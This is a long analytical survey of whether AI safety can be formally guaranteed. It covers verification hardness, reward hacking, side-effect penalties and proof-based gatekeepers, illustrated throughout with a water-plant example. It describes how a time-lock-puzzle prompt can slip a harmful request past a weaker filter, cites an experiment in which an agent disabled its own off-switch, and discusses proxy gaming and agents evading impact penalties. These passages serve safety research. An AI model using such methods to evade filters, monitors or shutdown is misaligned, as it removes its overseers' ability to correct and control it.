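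Verification is slow because of the bend in the ReLU function. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds on each unit's weighted sum. If the sum must lie between 2 and 5, for instance, the unit is always on. The verifier splits the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose.

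Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be even harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. If "accepts" means "produces a forbidden output", the problem is to decide whether any prompt can trigger one. This result proves that no fast general method exists, whereas the result for ReLU networks depends on an unproven assumption.

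The reason is that a small transformer can count extremely high. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number $N$, while the shortest input they accept is at least $2^{2^{cN}}$ symbols long for some constant $c$. When $cN$ is 10, that is about $10^{308}$ symbols. The result concerns a simplified form of attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other, and it allows inputs of any length. Deployed models have a maximum input length, which brings the problem back into NP, because anyone can check a bad prompt by running the model on it. Trying every prompt is still infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces.

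### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

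These are some of the networks that the competitors attempted, though they did not settle every problem:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets a stated condition for given ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
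| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | Changing between one pixel and all of them leaves the label unchanged |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units each, so a verifier could in principle face $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units. Early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes per problem.

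Most of the properties are local, so a proof that small changes to one photograph don't alter its label doesn't cover other photographs. Some benchmarks cover every state a controller can encounter within fixed bounds, but the controllers are networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers made them shallow and narrow because larger ones were too hard to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than these transformers.

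The sentence classifier comes closest to handling language. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, which matters where the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that then classifies the list.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a proof can fail for an input very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

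### Filters that are weaker than the model

If a large model is too hard to verify, a developer might put a smaller, verified network in front of it to filter its inputs, as the sentence benchmark's designers suggest. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter cannot work for some models.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to open. The maker picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and hides a message behind the value of

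$$x^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can compute this value quickly by first reducing the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to start from $x$ and square $t$ times in sequence.

An attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. Text generators choose at random among possible next words, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make these choices instead. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, takes the time needed to solve it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. A filter as powerful as the model might, but it would need about as much computing power, and someone would have to show that the filter itself was safe.

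The theorem shows only that some models of this kind exist. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles because its designers built it to, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They reply that contrived attacks have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to rely on a weak filter against a capable adversary, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that external filters can never make a model safe.

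The theorem also applies only if there are very many innocent prompts and the filter must let nearly all of them through. An operator at the water plant could instead limit prompts to a target water level chosen from a short menu, which leaves an attacker almost no room to hide a puzzle. This makes the system safer but much less useful as an adviser.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's outputs, and it holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model. But they construct the standard of harm along with the model, so that harmful answers look just like safe ones. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The harm is easy to recognise in a command to open the inlet valve when the tank is full, but it may be hard to recognise in the long-term effect of a business plan.

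### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what they want. There are $M$ objectives and $N$ agents, each with their own beliefs. For every objective, the agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of its value differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Nayebi's lower bound is that in some cases they need at least on the order of

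$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however they communicate.

In the proof, every agent has a private number, and each objective depends on the sum of these numbers. Two agents must exchange about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to agree on the sum to within $\varepsilon$, and the objectives are independent, so the number of bits grows in proportion to $M$. The factor $N^2$ is less well supported, because Nayebi counts the bits for each pair of agents separately, and one message can serve many pairs. In this example, the agents could pass a running total around a circle and then share the result, which takes on the order of $N \log(N/\varepsilon)$ bits. The difference hardly matters with one person and one AI system.

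Growth in proportion to $M$ is not much of a barrier by itself. For 1,000 objectives, two agents and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, ignoring constant factors. The number of bits grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, as it might if every combination of circumstances needed its own objective.

Nayebi also proves an upper bound containing the term $M N^2 D$, where $D$ is the number of possible states of a task. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the water plant give about a billion states. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's bounds grow exponentially with the number of states. But these bounds are for particular methods, and another method might have far lower ones. They also concern agreement on everything the agents care about, while keeping a tank from overflowing requires agreement on one thing.

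### Yao's five barriers

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible, and bases it on five mathematical barriers. Some steps in the argument hold, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

The computational barrier is mostly sound. Yao takes a logical formula with $m$ variables and defines a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. Yao extends the proof to nonzero error rates, but only those below $2^{-m}$, which is the error rate when the policy fails on a single input. Yao also argues that society will demand an error rate of at most $10^{-9}$. The proof doesn't cover that target for inputs of 30 bits or more, because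 $2^{-30}$ is smaller than $10^{-9}$.

Random testing can check such a target, but it would take about three billion trials without a failure to give 95% confidence that the error rate is below $10^{-9}$. Yao's strongest reply is that a highly capable system will seek out the rare inputs on which it fails, so a low average error rate provides little assurance. If that is right, developers need a proof that covers every input, and the hardness result applies again.

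Yao's argument for a geometric barrier fails. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, so training would almost never find one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. So if one network exceeds the required margin, all networks with close enough parameters exceed it too, and together they fill a positive volume. Yao's own experiment fits this conclusion better than the theorem, because about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of zero volume would almost certainly have produced none.

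Two other results depend on the same idea. The argument that training paths will miss the safe set assumes as an axiom that the set is thin, and the argument that no finite dataset can guarantee safety assumes that the set has probability zero.

Yao also calculates that only one in $2^{2^m}$ policies is safe, assuming that exactly one is. Suppose the water plant's controller reads one of 16 water levels and either opens or closes the inlet, so there are 65,536 possible policies. If the inlet must be closed at the top four levels and may be open or closed at the others, 4,096 of these policies are safe, or one in 16.

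The claim that a system must see a rare disaster to learn from it holds only if the system learns by waiting for one to happen, which takes about $1/p$ observations for a disaster of probability $p$. Engineers can also reason about a disaster or simulate it. Yao only informally sketches the last barrier, that training for capability works against safety.

### Choosing systems that are easy to check

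Like the undecidability theorems, these hardness results concern whole classes of systems, and a developer can choose a system that is easy to check. Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a tool called Relusplitter to rewrite a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Other benchmarks use networks whose structure allows special fast algorithms, or networks trained to make later proofs easier.

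Networks that are easier to check can be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to resist small changes to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. One network labelled 83.54% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.04% that the label was correct and would stay the same under such changes. A wider version labelled 85.37% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.28%, and the share of problems that the verifier failed to settle within 1,000 seconds rose from 6.58% to 14.33%. This is a single comparison between small networks, but sceptics expect the same pattern on a larger scale, with proofs becoming harder to find as ability improves.

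The worst case also matters more if a superintelligent system writes the programs, since it could deliberately choose those that are hardest to check. A gatekeeper that requires certificates would refuse any program without one, which would make the system less useful but no less safe. However, Pérez-Acle notes that if every program that breaks a rule within its time limit had a short, quickly checkable certificate of the violation, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, which nobody has shown.

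A developer can also verify only a small component that limits the large network's actions, like the float switch at the water plant.

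## Can the safe limits be written down in advance?

Engineers can verify a float switch because its limit is a number, the height of the water. "Cause no harm" has no comparable measure, because it leaves open who counts, what to compare the outcome with, how long after the action to look, and how likely the harm has to be. If the water plant closes a main for repairs and a hospital loses pressure for ten minutes, reasonable people will disagree about whether the plant caused harm. Whoever writes the specification has to settle every such case before the system starts.

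Whether an action is safe sometimes depends on facts that nobody has yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that relies on a similar binding may emerge later, or may already be spreading unnoticed.

Ethical rules don't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to turn an English sentence such as "do not deceive" into a condition that a machine can test. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a common hope that AI systems with suitable ethical rules will be unlikely to harm people seriously. Deontological rules, which forbid kinds of act whatever the consequences, look attractive because many people accept them and they seem comparatively easy to implement.

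### Quantities, operations and effects

Developers can already state exact limits on physical quantities and on permitted operations. An AI agent acts through tools, which are software functions such as "send this email". "This agent may not modify the database" is an exact limit that a gatekeeper can enforce. Criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes such incidents to the tools the agents had for irreversible actions, including sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent work on labelling tools by capability and enforcing specifications based on those labels. A rule could then require a person's approval for any tool labelled "irreversible", though this would work only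 if the labels are right.

Limits on effects are much harder to state. A ban on false sentences would not prevent deception, because the system could truthfully report that the water-level reading had stayed normal all week and leave out that the sensor was stuck. A definition of deception would probably have to include what the listener comes to believe and what the system was trying to achieve, and no instrument measures either. Loss of human control is no easier to define. After ten years of following the system's advice, the staff might still be able to override every valve but none of them might know when they should, and there is no agreed test for when they lost control.

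Permitted operations can also have forbidden effects. In another of Großmann's examples, a developer asks a model to write a secure chat application and prohibits it from attacking software. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used library and avoids the affected function with an odd workaround. The model has not attacked any software, but the workaround may reveal the flaw to anyone who reads the code.

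### How a proxy fails

When people cannot state what they want, they usually measure a proxy, something that tends to accompany it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game whose designers rewarded a proxy. The boat scored well by spinning in circles to collect "powerups" instead of following the course.

A designer chooses a proxy because it correlates with the real aim across familiar behaviour. A strong optimiser searches far beyond that range, and the highest scores may lie where nobody has checked that the correlation holds. In some experiments, the true reward rises at first and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A proxy's success with a weak system is therefore poor evidence that it will work with a stronger one.

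Skalse and colleagues worked out when this can happen. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect. They call a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

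A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom does better. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no change in which rooms it cleans raises this proxy and lowers the true reward. But the proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom with a probability of 0.6 each, and never the kitchen. The proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.2, while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.2.

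Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so both rewards are linear functions of the same frequencies, like two tilted planes over one map. Unless the planes slope in exactly the same direction, some step on the map leads up one and down the other, and random policies make it possible to take small steps in every direction. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

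Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies even slightly, whether or not any training process would ever find that pair, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Still, the theorem shows that leaving things out of a reward is almost never safe by design.

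A safe limit differs from a reward because the system gains nothing by staying further inside it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A list of permitted operations restricts the policies. But a limit can also be a proxy. If the town wants nobody to go without water and writes the limit as "at most five complaints a day", a system with some other goal can comply by making complaints hard to submit.

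### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms at all by penalising change. The hope, according to Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, is that "have little impact" will be easier to specify than the full range of human values. The agent's reward at each step becomes

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

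Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by the options that an action closes off:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s; x)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent walks around the vase. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, but a large enough reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty.

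The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has an incentive to take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has an incentive to put it back afterwards to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives, but it misses delayed effects unless the agent also simulates what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution.

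Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|.$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under an auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

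Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, using auxiliary goals chosen at random. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model behaved well in all five, but a simpler version without a model disabled its own off-switch. In that world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The penalty compares disabling the switch at once with doing nothing for one step, and the two differ little because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at the discount factor they used.

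Better planning fixes that failure but not others. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is not a safe baseline for an agent driving a car on a highway. They also describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it chooses a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. A heavy enough penalty shuts the plant down, and a lighter one allows the toxic waste. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set the penalty's weight automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones to hold the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. Because this method learns from bad outcomes after they happen, it is little help against a catastrophe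 that can happen only once.

A measure of impact also has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI system that calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. They also note that an agent can get around a penalty on its own growing power by building a second agent, since the formula counts only the first agent's abilities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding "negative externalities", meaning harm to others. A superintelligent system would be very good at finding ways to satisfy that proxy, including ways that could still harm people.

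### A bound on the probability of harm

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests another general form for a limit. The document is the May 2026 thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, which has moved away from promoting gatekeepers for frontier AI and towards verification tools and societal resilience. A specification could put an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

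$$P(H \mid \text{system acts}) - P(H \mid \text{system does nothing}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the harmful outcome. If rain alone would overflow the tank with a probability of 0.001 a year and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the system may raise the probability to 0.001001 at most. Unlike a side-effect penalty, this limit leaves the system free to make large changes that have nothing to do with $H$.

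The comparison with inaction can make the limit too weak. Suppose the system takes over while the inlet is open, and doing nothing would flood the town with a probability of 0.9. A system that floods the town nine times out of ten would then comply. The operators could prevent this by adding an absolute cap, but they would still have to define $H$. This is easy for an overflow, but "people lose control" has no such definition, and the formula doesn't supply one. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving, and asks how the choice of acceptable risk can be legitimate in the eyes of the people it affects.

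### Whose values, and for how long?

Großmann argues that human values provide no unique, stable target. People disagree about the target, and even one person's wishes can conflict. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. During a drought, a household may instruct the plant to fill its swimming pool, although it is in the household's interest to have drinking water next month. Once people have chosen a target, developers have to infer it from behaviour, which is incomplete evidence of what anyone values.

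What people approve of also changes over time, and AI systems may contribute to the change. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and suggests that widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let them act on their own. This is a serious problem for any guarantee that a system will do only what people approve of, because the system can comply by changing what they approve of.

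One argument for setting limits in advance is that they require far less agreement than a full account of human values. People who disagree about taxes and religion can agree that no AI system may kill a million people, and they are unlikely to change their minds. Some proposals use similar reasoning to give a system a few ranked values, with obeying shutdown above its task. Großmann answers that this approach depends on people being able to identify catastrophic risks in advance. For instance, a small group of hackers might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. If an AI system explains the software and interprets the logs, each answer may be permissible, but together the answers can make the attack possible.

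Großmann's answer is stronger against lists of forbidden actions than against the reply it addresses. People can agree on an outcome to prevent without knowing every route to it, although proving that a system will avoid that outcome would require a world model that covers those routes. Loss of human control is the exception. Many people consider it catastrophic, but its definition depends on how much authority they are willing to hand over, and Großmann expects AI use to change that.

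Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. They argue that "follow human intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance to systems that serve many parties in many settings, and too little weight to the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects.

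Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried one such process in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, 2023). Some participants chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position in the group, and others knew theirs. Those who didn't know their position were more likely to prioritise the worst-off and to endorse that choice on reflection.

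Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, though people already accept many laws they voted against because they accept the procedure. A guarantee faces a larger problem, because a fair process produces principles in words. "Prioritise the worst-off" can be checked at the water plant only once someone translates it into a rule such as "every household gets 50 litres a day before any household gets more". The process can make such a number legitimate, but people still have to do the translation for each setting.

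### What can be specified now

| Kind of limit | Example | Can developers state it exactly in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | The water stays below five metres | Yes |
| Permitted operations | The agent may read the database but not change it | Yes, though permitted operations may combine to cause harm |
| Probability of a defined event | The system adds at most one in a million to the yearly chance of an overflow | Yes, once someone has chosen the number and the baseline |
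| Total side effects | The agent's ability to pursue other goals changes little | The formula is exact, but it does not measure harm |
| Effects on beliefs and authority | The system never deceives the staff or takes control from them | No |

Developers can set exact limits on more of the harm a system could do when it has fewer ways to act. If it can only set pumps and valves, its operators can write down most of what they fear. If it also gives advice, which is much of what people want from a superintelligent system, they can restrict who receives the advice and how long it is, but nobody can yet write an exact rule against misleading advice.

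## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world itself?

Even when a limit is exact, such as a maximum water level in a tank, a proof that an AI system will respect it applies to a model of the world. The real tank may differ from the model in a way that lets the water rise above the limit.

The best-known plan for getting such proofs comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper calls for developers of dangerous systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

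### The parts of a guaranteed safe system

The plan does not require anyone to understand the AI system itself, which may be an enormous neural network. What matters is that its outputs pass a check before they affect anything. At the water plant, this would work as follows:

1. Engineers build a world model that predicts how each command changes the water level and how uncertain the prediction is.
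2. The people affected agree on a specification, such as a maximum level or a maximum yearly probability of exceeding it.
3. The AI system proposes a command, or a whole control program.
4. A verifier checks whether the proposal meets the specification according to the world model, and a gatekeeper blocks it if the check fails.
5. While the proposal is in force, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions.
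6. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the plant to a safe state.

The backup is there because switching a system off can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets a demanding condition that the world model of a guaranteed safe system should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what might happen. The paper grades world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics rank above those. One system can mix grades, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around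 it.

Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. That may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as readable code, or learning it from data. They warn that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

### A tank that stays below 80 litres

Consider a small tank at the plant with a limit of 80 litres. The gatekeeper adds up the flows through the pipes it has in its model, and passes a command only if the net inflow is at most $0.1 \times (80 - x)$ litres a minute, where $x$ is the current level. At 40 litres the tank may gain 4 litres a minute, at 70 litres it may gain 1, and at 80 litres it may gain nothing. In symbols,

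$$\frac{dx}{dt} \le 0.1\,(80 - x).$$

To prove that the level stays below 80, let $g = 80 - x$ be the gap that remains. The rule means that $dg/dt \ge -0.1\,g$, so the quantity $g\,e^{0.1t}$ never decreases, and therefore

$$g(t) \ge g(0)\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

If the gap is positive at the start, it stays positive forever. The proof doesn't depend on who chooses the commands or why, so it holds even if a superintelligent system chooses them in order to cause a flood.

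Engineers call a function like $g$ a barrier function, and it serves as the certificate. Anyone can check it by confirming one inequality, without simulating every possible sequence of commands. Nobody can write such a function by hand for complicated machinery, but Ammann notes that developers can train a neural network to find one, because checking a candidate is much easier than finding it.

Now suppose that an old pipe, missing from the model, adds 2 litres a minute. If the system uses its full allowance, the real level follows

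$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1\,(80 - x) + 2 = 0.1\,(100 - x),$$

and settles at 100 litres. Starting from 40, the water passes 80 after about 11 minutes, when the model puts it at 67. Above 80 the rule does require the system to pump water out, but too slowly. At 100 litres it demands a net outflow of 2 litres a minute, which is exactly what the old pipe replaces. A tank with its rim at 90 litres would overflow after about 18 minutes.

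Timing can cause the same failure. The proof assumes that the system adjusts the flow continuously. A controller that read the level at 40 litres and then held the permitted 4 litres a minute for 15 minutes would also bring the tank to 100 litres.

### What a superintelligent system cannot do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI. They point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Their argument also relies on a small verifier being able to check a proof from an untrusted author. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a verifier would take a few hundred lines of human-written code.

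Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to physical devices. Their "provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the hardware's rules. A "provable contract" would be a secure chip that checks each action against a formal rule before the device acts, so that a drone would not take off, or a DNA synthesiser start, without a proof of safety. Other contracts would govern who may change the rules and how, for instance by a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs running on such hardware will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them out as ordinary code with proofs attached.

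Their claim about impossibility is correct, and the leaking tank does not contradict it. The level provably cannot pass 80 while the inequality holds, but the old pipe makes the inequality false. A superintelligent system that wanted to flood the plant would look for an assumption that was already false, or that it could make false, rather than try to refute the theorem.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose verifying the hardware as well, starting from simple sensors and chips that reveal any tampering. This would close many gaps, but the lowest layer would still depend on a claim about a physical object, such as that the factory built the chip as designed, which people can support only by inspection and measurement.

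Omohundro has also cited Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms, and a statement can be true of one system without being true in all of them. For example, Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own certificate is safe but has no certificate under its rulebook. Omohundro's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Complicated systems are rarely secure by luck, and a capable attacker will look for whatever their designers missed.

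### What engineers can model today

In a 2024 critique of both proposals, Andrew Dickson objected that nobody has a proof of this kind for any engineered system in the physical world. He argued that if such proofs were practical, they would be so valuable that several examples would come to mind immediately.

Dickson's closest example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical process of landing or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, which would mean that perfect code leaves the other four fifths in place.

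People and biology are even harder to model. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes of storage. A modeller judging whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone would not know whose mind to model, because the reader may forward the answer to anyone.

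Dickson raised the separate problem of confirming that a proof applies to a particular machine. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make a dangerous sequence, the buyer still has to check that it is the machine described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Ammann has suggested cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but these work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Ammann still listed the problem as unsolved in May 2026.

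Dickson expected AI to become good at finding proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and data. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs, so building an accurate model is now the slower step.

A proof about a model is probably more likely to fail because the model leaves out a fact about the particular system than because its physics is wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that exotic conditions such as black holes don't arise in a water plant. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require that the system never create conditions outside the range where the theories are known to be accurate. But they point out that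 even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, the old pipe at the water plant was consistent with known physics, but the engineers didn't know it was there.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, likes formal tools as a complement to current practice but rejects the paper's core claims. He complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but describe the dangers of general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The complaint is fair when applied to a superintelligent system, which people want for problems far more open-ended than those settings.

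### Models that allow for ignorance

Ammann, who also co-wrote the position paper, replied to these critics that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether it is 20 or 45. For a guarantee to be sound, the model only has to allow for whatever actually happens.

The engineers at the plant could therefore admit that they may have missed a pipe. If they allow for an unknown inflow of up to $a$ litres a minute, the gatekeeper must subtract $a$ from what it lets through:

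$$\text{permitted net inflow} = 0.1\,(80 - x) - a.$$

If the true extra inflow is $w$ and the system uses its full allowance, the level settles at $80 + 10(w - a)$ litres.

| Unknown inflow allowed for (litres a minute) | Actual extra inflow (litres a minute) | Where the level settles (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing for 2 litres a minute restores the guarantee, but leaves a quarter of the tank unused when there is no leak. Allowing for 8 makes the tank useless, because the gatekeeper would keep it empty. If the engineers allow for 2 and the actual inflow is 3, the water passes the limit again. A conservative model replaces the assumption "there is no other pipe" with "no other pipe carries more than 2 litres a minute". The second assumption is much safer, but somebody still has to justify the 2-litre figure.

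Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, so they propose listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one. At the water plant, the full set includes an employee opening the inlet by hand and leaving it open. No command would then pass the check unless a mechanical lock kept the inlet shut. If the engineers leave that behaviour out, they are assuming that no employee will do it, but an AI system that writes advice for the staff might persuade someone to.

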